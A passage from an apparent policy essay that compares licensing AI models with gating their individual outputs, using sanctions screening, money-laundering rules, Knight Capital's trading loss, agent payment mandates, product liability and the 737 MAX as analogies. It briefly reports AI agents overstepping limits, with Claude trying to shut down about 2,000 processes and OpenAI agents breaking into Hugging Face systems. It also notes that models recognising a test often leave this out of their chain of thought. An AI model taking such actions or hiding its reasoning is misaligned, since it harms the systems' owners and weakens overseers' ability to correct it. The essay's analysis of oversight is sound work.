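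Finally, the check has to be cheap compared with the harm it prevents. A vaccine test can take days of laboratory work because one test covers a whole batch. Most AI outputs reach one person, so each check has to cost very little. Anthropic's weapons classifier easily meets this condition because it costs little to run and the harm could be enormous. A physician who spends three minutes checking each renewal probably costs more than the $4 Doctronic charges for it. Delay matters too. Classifiers reduce it by working while the model is still writing, as vaccine laboratories do by testing alongside the maker. An agent about to delete a hospital's records can wait much longer for a check than a person chatting with a model.

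The FDA's exemptions suggest that a gate could be relaxed after a long clean record with a stable process, and only until the process changes. AI developers will find this standard hard to meet because they change their models so often that a record may go out of date before it is long enough to be good evidence. A clean record is also weaker grounds for relaxing a gate when the danger comes from attackers. A gate against weapons advice might block nothing for months simply because nobody with serious intent had tried to get any.

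## What do payment screening and trading controls show?

Banks and brokers already check individual payments and orders automatically, too fast for a person to review each one. Sanctions screening checks names, and nearly all of its alerts are false. Money laundering rarely shows up in a single payment, so banks have to add payments together and watch accounts over time. In share trading, a limit on the total across orders can matter more than any check on a single order.

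### Following one payment

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes lists of people and organisations whose money American banks must freeze or refuse to handle. Banks use software to compare the names in each payment with these lists.

Suppose a company in Ohio asks its bank to pay a premium to Mellot Insurance Corp., an imaginary business. OFAC's list includes Mellat Insurance Company. The two names are a test case from Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a study by Federal Reserve staff. If the software looked only for exact matches, a sanctioned company could escape by changing one letter, so banks use "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two names are. One common method counts the single-character changes that turn one name into the other. Without "Corp." and "Company", each name has 16 characters,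 including the space, and they differ in one:

similarity = 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94

That is 94 on a scale of 0 to 100. Allen and Hatfield consider alert thresholds between 80 and 95 realistic. A bank with a threshold of 90 would stop the premium, but one with a threshold of 95 would let it through.

A higher threshold also misses more sanctioned names. "N.P.C. Int'l" is plainly the same company as the listed "NPC International", but the same method scores the pair only 29. Software can remove punctuation and expand abbreviations first, which fixes this case but creates other errors, since "St." can mean "Street" or "Saint".

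An alert on the premium goes to a human reviewer. OFAC guidance updated in September 2026 recommends comparing the full list entry, such as addresses and registration numbers, with what the bank knows about the customer, and asking for documents if necessary. Mellot's address and registration number differ from those on the list, so the reviewer releases the payment.

If several details had matched, the reviewer would check whether a licence or exemption allowed the payment. If neither did, the bank would have to block or reject it. To block a payment, the bank freezes the money in a separate account that earns interest. It rejects a payment, refusing to carry it out, when sanctions forbid the payment but no blocked person has a property interest in the money. Either way, the bank must report to OFAC within 10 business days.

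Banks increasingly make the difficult decisions about whether a payment matches the government's list. In *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015), OFAC generally advised banks to discuss a payment with the agency before blocking it if they did not have an exact match. Under the 2026 guidance, OFAC does not confirm matches, and a bank may proceed if it can reasonably determine that a match is invalid. If a bank freezes a customer's money by mistake, the customer must take the matter up with the bank, because OFAC accepts requests to release such money only from the organisation that blocked it.

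### False alarms

The European Commission's *Benefits of Instant Payments* (2022) reported that providers rejected between 0.4 and 9.4 per cent of cross-border instant payments in euros because of sanctions screening, a range based on payment firms' own figures. The paper said that 99.8 per cent of those rejections were wrong.

Out of 100,000 payments, a provider at the top of this range would reject 9,400, including about 19 that involved a sanctioned person. A provider at the bottom would reject 400, including about one that did. So the false alarm rate could be as low as 0.4 per cent even though only one alert in 500 was genuine. Sanctioned people make so few payments that a small error rate on everyone else's produces nearly all the alerts. A weapons classifier has the same problem, since very few of a chatbot's users want to build a weapon. Reviewers who clear 499 false alerts for each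 genuine one might also become less careful, as the testers in Anthropic's study of coding approvals did when harmless requests piled up.

Instant euro payments add to the problem because they must arrive within 10 seconds. A person can't investigate an alert in that time, so providers used to reject flagged payments. Since January 2025, a 2024 EU regulation has required these providers to check all their own customers against the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. They may not check the payer and payee against those lists during a payment.

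This replaces a check on each payment with approval of the users, much like vetted access to an AI model. It works because the risk depends on who the customer is, which rarely changes between payments, and because the providers at both ends have checked their own customers. The regulation leaves other checks in place, including those against money laundering. The same approach would work poorly for most harmful AI outputs, because a vetted user can ask for something harmless and then something dangerous on the same day.

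Providers must now report each year what share of payments they reject because of these sanctions. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, collects the figures from national authorities for the Commission. The Commission has until October 2028 to assess whether the new method works.

Better matching could also reduce false alarms. Allen and Hatfield took 689 names and addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with an identical entry, a genuine variation, a similar entry that was not a match and an unrelated entry. Across a range of thresholds, large language models raised 92 per cent fewer false alarms than the best older method and found about 11 per cent more of the true matches. If live screening improved as much, there would still be about 40 false alarms for every genuine match.

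The models were also very slow, taking about three minutes for 400 comparisons that the older methods finished in about seven thousandths of a second. At that rate, comparing one name with 1,000 list entries would take seven and a half minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a two-stage gate like the one Anthropic uses against weapons requests. An older method clears pairs that score below 45 and flags those above 98, and the language model judges only the rest. This cut the time by 45 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Real traffic would probably be harder to screen, because the test used organisations in ten countries with Latin alphabets, while many names on OFAC's lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi.

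### Why one deposit reveals little

A sanctioned name appears in the payment itself, but evidence that the money came from crime usually doesn't. For example, a drug dealer's $9,000 cash deposit looks the same as a restaurant's.

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), a history and assessment of the American rules, customers soon learned to split large deposits into smaller ones, and Congress responded by making it illegal to split deposits to avoid a report. Doing this is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly.

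Banks must also add together cash deposits made on one business day if they know the deposits are by or for the same person. Three deposits of $4,000 at three branches therefore count as $12,000, and the bank has to report them. Deposits of $9,000 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday would not trigger that report. But banks also monitor accounts over time, and these deposits just under the limit would probably lead to a suspicious activity report if the customer normally handles little cash. This monitoring depends on a record of earlier steps, as does a gate that follows an AI agent's execution path.

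That record usually covers only one bank. A customer can spread deposits over several banks, none of which knows about all of them, although a 2001 law encouraged banks to share information. Judge and Kashyap describe how closer scrutiny of banks also pushed money towards other businesses that transfer funds, where supervision is much weaker. Someone seeking help with an attack could similarly divide the questions between several AI companies, or put the most suspicious ones to an open-weight model without a gate.

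These reports are mostly monitoring rather than gating. The bank normally accepts the deposit and sends the report to the government, which may use it in an investigation months later.

The $10,000 threshold has never changed, although $10,000 in 1970 was worth more than $80,000 today. Inflation has therefore brought far more ordinary transactions into the system, even though Congress never decided that they had become more dangerous.

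### How much criminal money is stopped?

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, compares the money authorities recover with estimates of what criminals earn. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that the policy helps authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion criminals earn each year, or 0.1 per cent. Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered. In an article for interest.co.nz, Pol cites a 2011 United Nations estimate of a 0.2 per cent success rate.

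The UN calculation started with earlier studies of criminal income, which suggested a total of about 3.6 per cent of the world's economic output. Nobody can measure that income directly, so all such percentages are rough. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that the findings can't be definitive. But the result doesn't depend on a precise total. If criminals earned only $1 trillion, a third of Pol's figure, recovering $3 billion would still be 0.3 per cent of that.

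It is harder to judge whether the rules fail, because recovering money is only part of their purpose. They may also deter some crimes or make them less profitable, and bank records help convict people whose money is already gone. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, asks whether the target is laundering itself or the crimes that produce the money. Seizures are a poor measure of success if the aim is to reduce drug dealing.

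Judge and Kashyap think the system is clearly better than having no rules but probably falls far short of what is possible. They also see a conflict between catching launderers, protecting civil liberties and giving people access to banking. AI companies face a version of this conflict, because a gate can only look for harm across a user's whole history if the company keeps that history, including the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

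### The Market Access Rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on every order, its own or a customer's, before the order reaches the market. The checks must stop orders that would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also stop orders that appear to be mistakes, such as duplicates or orders with an unreasonable price or size.

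The broker generally has to keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, so it can't just rely on a customer's own software. It must review the checks at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC requires brokers to have these checks and can punish them if the checks are inadequate, but it doesn't approve the trading program or inspect each order.

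### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, failed to meet this requirement. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened on 1 August 2012.

Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

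In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

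SMARS sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. These produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several checks, but none of them stopped the orders:

| Check | What Knight had | Why it did not work |
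|---|---|---|
| Price of each order | A cap of 9.5 per cent above or below the market price | It did not apply to these 212 orders |
| Orders sent against orders received | Nothing adequate in SMARS | SMARS kept filling orders that were already complete |
| Limit on one account | $2 million for the account where the unwanted trades collected | Knight had not linked it to anything that could stop orders |
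| Limit on the whole firm | No automatic limit | Staff had to notice the danger and intervene |
| Monitoring by staff | A screen showing positions after each trade | It gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged in heavy trading |

The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a check on the size of each order would have found nothing unusual. The orders were dangerous because of their total size. Knight accumulated the unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a $2 million limit that could stop orders would have taken effect in about a second, and a $100 million limit for the whole firm in about 40 seconds. Knight would still have lost money, but probably a small fraction of the $460 million it did lose.

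A limit like this is especially useful in an emergency because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. Knight's staff did not understand the fault they faced. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those too.

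The same kind of limit would suit AI agents that can delete files, send messages or spend money. When Claude tried to shut down about 2,000 processes at Anthropic, a classifier had to judge whether the user had wanted that. An hourly cap on shutdowns could have stopped most of the damage without that judgement, but it would also interrupt an engineer who wanted to close 2,000 processes.

Knight's controls remained inadequate after the rule took effect in 2011. The firm listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

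### Should a regulator approve the algorithm?

An advance test of Knight's new code might well have found nothing wrong, because the code worked on all seven servers that had it and the fault was in the installation. The SEC found that a second person checking the servers could have prevented the disaster. In aviation terms, Knight needed a better airworthiness check on each installed copy more than a better type certificate.

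The EU requires firms to check both a trading algorithm and its orders. Under its MiFID II rules, which have applied since January 2018, a firm must test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise it, and the firm introduces it under preset limits, such as limits on the value of its orders. Once the algorithm is running, each order must pass checks on price, value and volume. The firm also needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders.

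The kill function would have only partly helped Knight. It can't undo completed trades, and unless the firm also stops the faulty program, the program can send new orders as soon as the old ones are cancelled.

Under MiFID II, a firm approves its own trading algorithms, so this is not licensing in the sense of *Certified Safe*. The firm must notify the regulator that it uses algorithmic trading, and the regulator can demand details of its strategies, limits and tests.

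In 2015 the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed going further in one respect. Its Regulation AT would have required some firms that traded for themselves through direct electronic access to register with the agency. These firms would also have had to test their algorithms, keep the source code and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena. After strong objections, the agency proposed in 2016 that the commissioners would have to approve any request to inspect the code, though it still would not have needed a subpoena.

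Supporters argued that registration would reveal who was running the fastest trading programs, some of whom the agency did not directly supervise. Access to code could help investigators reconstruct a market crash or tell a programming mistake from deliberate manipulation. A firm that knew it might have to show its code would also have more reason to keep good records of changes.

Opponents, including J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, objected that firms would lose the legal protection that a subpoena requirement gives them. A trading firm's code can be its most valuable property, and a government collection of such code would attract thieves. Code also reveals only part of how an algorithm will behave, because its behavior also depends on the market and on other firms' algorithms.

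The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted three general principles for exchanges instead. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading. It must also put every electronic order through risk checks and promptly report significant disruptions to the agency. Supporters wanted rules that would not go out of date as technology changed. Critics thought the principles were too vague and relied too much on the exchanges, which earn fees from the trading they are supposed to control.

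Knight's case suggests that access to code is more useful after an accident than during one. No regulator could have read the program in 45 minutes, but investigators needed to know about the old function and the missing counter to explain the losses. An AI model's weights would help investigators much less, because nobody can read the reasons for a decision in weights as an engineer can in ordinary code. Records of the agent's actions and its gate's decisions would probably be more useful.

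### When an AI agent pays

Sanctions screening and spending limits don't check whether the customer wanted the purchase an AI agent is making. A stolen card number and a confused agent can produce the same payment request.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, uses "mandates", which are digitally signed records of what the user authorised. For example, if a user asks an agent to find running shoes and is present once it has chosen a pair, the shop signs an offer listing the shoes and the price, and the user signs to accept it. This creates a cart mandate, and the signatures would make any later change to the price or the delivery address detectable.

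If the user will be away, they sign an intent mandate in advance. It might allow the agent to spend up to $120 on size 9 running shoes before Friday. The agent can then buy a pair for $110 but has no authority to buy one for $150. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the user's bank that an agent is involved and whether the user was present, so they can apply stricter checks.

This resembles the signed attestations that Salfeld-Nebgen proposes for prescriptions, except that here the main evidence is the user's own consent. It gives a shop or bank stronger evidence to check than the agent's account of what the user wanted. This evidence also matters in a dispute, especially where the law requires a bank to refund an unauthorised payment even if the bank did nothing wrong.

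A mandate can't show that a purchase is good. A dishonest website could persuade the agent to buy poor shoes for $119, and the purchase would still be within the limits. A vague mandate, such as "buy whatever I need for the trip", barely protects the user. Somebody also has to track what the agent has spent. Otherwise the agent could use the authority for one $120 purchase to make ten, each of which would look valid on its own.

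In 2026 the protocol was still a voluntary industry standard, and it had competitors. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, announced in January, is a broader system for shopping through agents and can use the mandates for payment. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have their own protocol, which gives the shop a payment token limited to a particular seller and amount. Visa has another, which helps shops recognise approved agents. An agent that has a user's card details and can fill in an ordinary checkout page can still pay without a mandate, unless the shop or the bank requires one.

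## Who answers for harm that gets through?

Arthritis patients who take methotrexate usually take it once a week. Suppose a clinic's AI agent orders 10 milligrams a day instead of 10 a week, and the drug poisons the patient. The clinic bought the agent from its developer, and another company runs the gate. The gate's rule limited the size of each dose but not how often the patient could take it, so the order passed. At least five parties might share the blame.

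| Party | Possible fault under licensing | Possible fault under gating |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Missed or hid the model's tendency to confuse weekly and daily doses | Left the gate to catch a mistake that better training could have fixed |
| Deployer (the clinic) | Used the agent for drugs outside its licence | Did not give the gate the patient's earlier prescriptions |
| Gate operator | None, unless the licence requires a gate | Wrote a rule that ignored how often the patient takes the drug |
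| Certifier | Passed the model after weak tests | Passed the gate without trying this kind of error |
| Regulator | Approved the model on poor evidence | Approved a rule with an obvious gap |

Under licensing, a lawsuit would probably centre on whether the model should have reached the clinic at all. Under gating, it would centre on one wrong decision, which is easier to identify, although the developer and the clinic could both blame the gate. US courts have few precedents for dividing liability. A researcher quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) calls it "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

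The regulator is the least likely to pay. US law generally protects federal agencies from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, but not when officials break a mandatory rule. The Supreme Court applied this exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), after a baby caught polio from a vaccine. The family could sue over claims that officials had licensed the vaccine without the required test data and released a batch that did not meet the standard. An AI regulator that skipped a compulsory test might face a similar claim, but one that misjudged an uncertain result probably would not.

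### When approval protects the maker

Charles Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery after a Medtronic catheter burst in his coronary artery in 1996. His doctor had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, though the label set a limit of 8 and advised against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's. Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, arguing among other things that the catheter's design was defective. They lost in the Supreme Court in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

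The Court relied on a clause in the 1976 law that brought medical devices under federal review. The clause stops states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, so the Court held that its approved design was itself a federal requirement. A jury that found the design defective would in effect impose a different requirement. The majority also thought juries were less able than the FDA to judge a device, because they hear from the injured patient but not from the patients the device has helped.

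*Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) had reached the opposite result for a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance, which meant the FDA had found it similar to an older device but had never formally reviewed its safety. The Court held that this clearance did not impose a federal requirement on the pacemaker's design, so the patient's claims could proceed. At the time, the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and about 20 on a 510(k) clearance.

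A patient can still sue the maker of a fully approved device for breaking the FDA's rules, for example by building the device differently from the approved design. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Riegel*, replied that such suits don't help people hurt by a device that met every rule and was still unsafe. Congress had passed the 1976 law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women, and Ginsburg doubted that Congress meant to take away patients' right to sue. Drug makers had faced both FDA approval and lawsuits for decades.

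In June 2026 the Court applied *Riegel* to pesticides. It ruled 7 to 2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that people cannot sue over a missing cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert interprets the decision as also applying to other products whose statutes contain similar clauses, including cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs.

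So the effect of a model licence would depend mainly on whether Congress put such a clause in the licensing law. Without one, the developer could show the jury its licence as evidence of care, but could still lose. If the law had the clause and requirements as detailed as those in *Certified Safe*, the poisoned patient probably could not argue that the approved model should have been safer. The patient could still sue the developer for breaking a condition of the licence, and the clinic for its own choices. A licence granted because a model resembled its predecessor would be more like the clearance in *Lohr* and might not protect anyone from being sued.

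Giving more protection to products that have passed a stricter review makes some sense. But even the strictest review now possible for a frontier model produces weaker evidence than a clinical trial, and a *Riegel* clause would still protect the developer. Ginsburg also noted that the Court had not decided what happens when a defect is discovered only after approval. Defects in AI models may usually be discovered that late, because people keep finding new ways to use and attack the models.

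Gating a model doesn't create this kind of protection by itself, because nobody has approved the model. But if a regulator approves the gate's rule, the gate operator could make Medtronic's argument about the missing limit on frequency.

### What the US bills would do

The Trump administration has treated lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing law gives victims some recourse. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, discussed in the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, a federal court let a product liability claim over a chatbot go forward. But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent chose the action itself. Law professor Gabriel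 Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable.

The bills in Congress differ on who should pay. The RISE Act would give developers immunity when a professional, such as a doctor, uses their product to serve a client, provided the developers publish documentation of how the model works and where it fails. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a developer has 30 days to update the documentation after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it misses that deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses immunity for that harm. When the immunity applies, a doctor who signed the methotrexate order would carry most of the risk. If the agent dealt with the patient directly, the immunity would not apply because no professional would be involved.

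The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would let victims sue developers in federal court. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a product that breaks a safety rule would count as defective, and that a developer could be liable for some defects despite taking "all possible care". The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary adds that a deployer could sometimes owe the same damages in the developer's place. A developer could not use its contract with the clinic to escape liability. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn is similar, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It would treat a deployer as a developer if the deployer substantially modifies a product or deliberately misuses it. If the developer and deployer are both at fault, the victim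 could collect the full amount from either.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers hacking. The bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). It would apply to an agent that broke into a hospital's computers, but not to one that ordered the wrong dose for a patient.

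A template for state legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, covers only catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't apply to the poisoning of a single patient. It places all the liability on frontier developers and exempts deployers and users. A developer that publishes a model's weights would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions. This would give the developer a reason to be careful before release, while it still controls the model.

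### Liability without fault

American sanctions law is an example of holding a checker liable for everything it misses. A bank that lets through a prohibited payment can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, that a sanctioned person was involved. In 2025 the maximum penalty under the main sanctions statute was about $378,000 or twice the value of the payment, whichever was greater. The same statute protects a bank from lawsuits over payments it blocks in good faith, so the bank risks less by wrongly blocking a payment than by wrongly letting one through.

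The effect on a gate is easy to work out. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, L what the operator pays if it lets a harmful one through, and k what it loses by blocking a harmless one. Blocking is cheaper for the operator when

p × L > (1 − p) × k

or, rearranged, when p is above k/(k + L). Suppose a wrong prescription costs the operator $200,000 and a blocked one costs it only a $4 fee. It will block any order with a risk above about 1 in 50,000. But a patient who goes without a needed drug also loses something. If that loss averages $400, the threshold that counts everyone's costs is about 1 in 500. The operator would then block all the orders whose risk lies between those two figures, although on average it would be better to let them through.

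One remedy is to hold the operator responsible for wrongful blocks too, either by making it compensate the people affected or by limiting false alarms, as China's test for chatbots does. Another is a negligence rule, under which the operator pays only if it failed to take reasonable care with its gate. That weakens the incentive to block too much, but a patient harmed by an output that a reasonable gate missed gets nothing. The court also has to decide what miss rate is reasonable, and most kinds of AI output have no accepted figure.

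OFAC can hold a bank liable without fault, but it considers the quality of the bank's compliance programme when setting the penalty, and halves the starting amount if the bank reports the violation itself. Banks still have reason to be cautious, though a careful bank is unlikely to pay the maximum for one honest mistake.

The argument for strict liability, which would make AI developers liable without fault, is strongest where victims can't find out what went wrong. Proving carelessness means knowing what tests the developer ran and what it ignored, and the company holds most of that evidence. At the hearing that Roll Call covered, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. A developer's incentives also differ from a bank's, because it can improve the model as well as block more outputs, and it loses customers if the product becomes useless.

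### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), let victims claim without proving carelessness, but they must still show that the product was defective. The rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, including software, unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. They cover death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless it is used only for work, and loss of data that is not used for work at all. Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used these rules after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

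A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts weigh all the circumstances, which must include the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale and, for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. A gate sold to stop dangerous prescriptions is such a product, but one miss would not automatically make it defective.

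The patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court presumes a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut each of these presumptions. If an agent changes a weekly dose to a daily one, that might well count as an obvious malfunction.

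Following the rules is a defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. The gate's maker could use this defence if a regulation had dictated a dose rule with no limit on frequency, but not if it had merely passed a conformity assessment. That result is close to the opposite of *Riegel*. The maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might try this argument for a failure that appeared only in ordinary use, but the argument would have to cover the whole period in which it controlled the model, since it could have kept testing and sent out updates.

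If the defective model is a component of a clinic's prescribing tool, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker of the tool or the maker of the model. A contract can't limit what either maker owes the patient. The clinic counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and puts it into service. If it simply uses the product, it isn't a manufacturer, and the patient would have to sue it under national law.

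### What the records can prove

Licensing leaves a file of tests on the model, and gating can leave a log of decisions on individual outputs. Suppose the developer tested the model on 2,000 prescriptions and it confused weekly with daily doses in six. The test file proves that the developer knew of the danger, and a court can ask whether 3 errors in 1,000 was acceptable, but the file can't show what happened to a particular patient. If the file contains no such test, the court can ask why not.

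A good log records the order, the facts available to the gate, the version of the rule and the result. An investigator could use it to establish that the gate had the patient's weekly prescription, that the rule ignored it and that the gate operator, not the clinic, had left the limit out. If the log is signed, like the one in Salfeld-Nebgen's hub, the investigator can also detect later tampering. But finding out whether the mistake was isolated or part of a pattern takes thousands of entries, including the patients' outcomes.

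A log of actions also doesn't explain why the model made the mistake. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the Senate that developers should preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes out as it works. That would help, but models that show internal signs of recognising a test often write nothing about it, so they may also leave out other things that affected a decision.

A bill described by the Office of Congressman Lieu would require companies to keep a model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its activity) after certain incidents. Investigators could then give the same model the same request 1,000 times. If it ordered the daily dose in 30 of those runs, the error rate would be about 3 per cent, and the developer would have trouble arguing that the mistake was unforeseeable. Investigators would also need the agent's instructions, the patient's record from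 that day and the gate's settings to recreate the original conditions.

A company that keeps full records may be collecting evidence against itself. The EU's presumption about undisclosed evidence gives companies less reason to withhold a log, but it applies to evidence they have, and a company that never kept a log has nothing to disclose. Lawmakers who want logs therefore have to require them in advance and say how long companies must keep them.

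### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. They act on the agency's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing used this arrangement for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply.

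The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start of the 737 MAX project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing made the plane's MCAS flight control software considerably more powerful but did not send the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

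The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA within the company knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered reported undue pressure. The committee also found cases where FAA managers had overruled their own experts after Boeing objected, so government checkers are not necessarily independent either.

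Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do this work, and supervisors who interfere with them face penalties. The agency must also examine the assumptions behind critical new systems before it delegates their approval. A licensing agency for AI would face the same pressure to delegate, since most of the people who understand a frontier model work for its developer. The MAX case suggests that such an agency should at least review the novel and dangerous features itself, and require developers to tell it directly about any change that makes an approved feature more powerful.

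### Private verifiers of AI

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed. The verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act are a version of this idea.

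Developers might choose whichever verifier is easiest to please. Sexton warns that verifiers paid by the laboratories they audit could become rubber stamps, though private verifiers might also insulate decisions from White House politics. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. This works if the government can observe bad results in time. It could count wrong prescriptions, but it couldn't use past results to tell a lax verifier from a strict one when the harm is a disaster that has never happened.

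Another answer is to stop developers from choosing their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. This cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

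That is strong evidence for assigning AI evaluators in the same way. However, the treatment also included repeat measurements, which are harder to do for AI. A second team can measure the same chimney, but if two teams disagree about whether a model would deceive its operators, a third may not settle it. A regulator could still repeat the parts of an evaluation that have clear answers, such as whether a known attack gets past the safeguards.

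Certifiers might also be more careful if they had to pay for their mistakes. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality controls of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV had been negligent. But AI verifiers facing the same liability might refuse to certify anything doubtful, or find that no insurer would cover them.

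A company that runs a gate on its own product has a conflict of interest too. It loses sales when the gate blocks a harmless output, while a miss often harms someone else. Here the Gujarat method should work better than it does for whole models, because an evaluator can plant cases with known answers. The evaluator could send 1,000 wrong prescriptions through the gate unannounced and stop any that passed from reaching a pharmacy. If 30 passed, the miss rate would be about 3 per cent, which the evaluator could compare with the company's own figure. It could measure false alarms in the same way, using harmless prescriptions. The planted cases would have to look like real ones, or the company could behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen did.

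## What does each approach cost?

Licensing costs a roughly fixed sum for each release, plus whatever people lose while they wait for the model. Gating adds a small cost to every output, and its false alarms cause trouble. Both kinds of check miss some harm, which a fair comparison must include.

### Two formulas

Over a model's lifetime, the cost of licensing is roughly

C_L = F + T × V + N × p_L × H

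F is the cost of the tests and the review, T is the number of days the review delays the release, and V is the value lost per day of delay. N is the number of outputs the model produces, p_L is the share of those outputs that are harmful even though the model passed, and H is the average harm from a harmful output.

The cost of gating is

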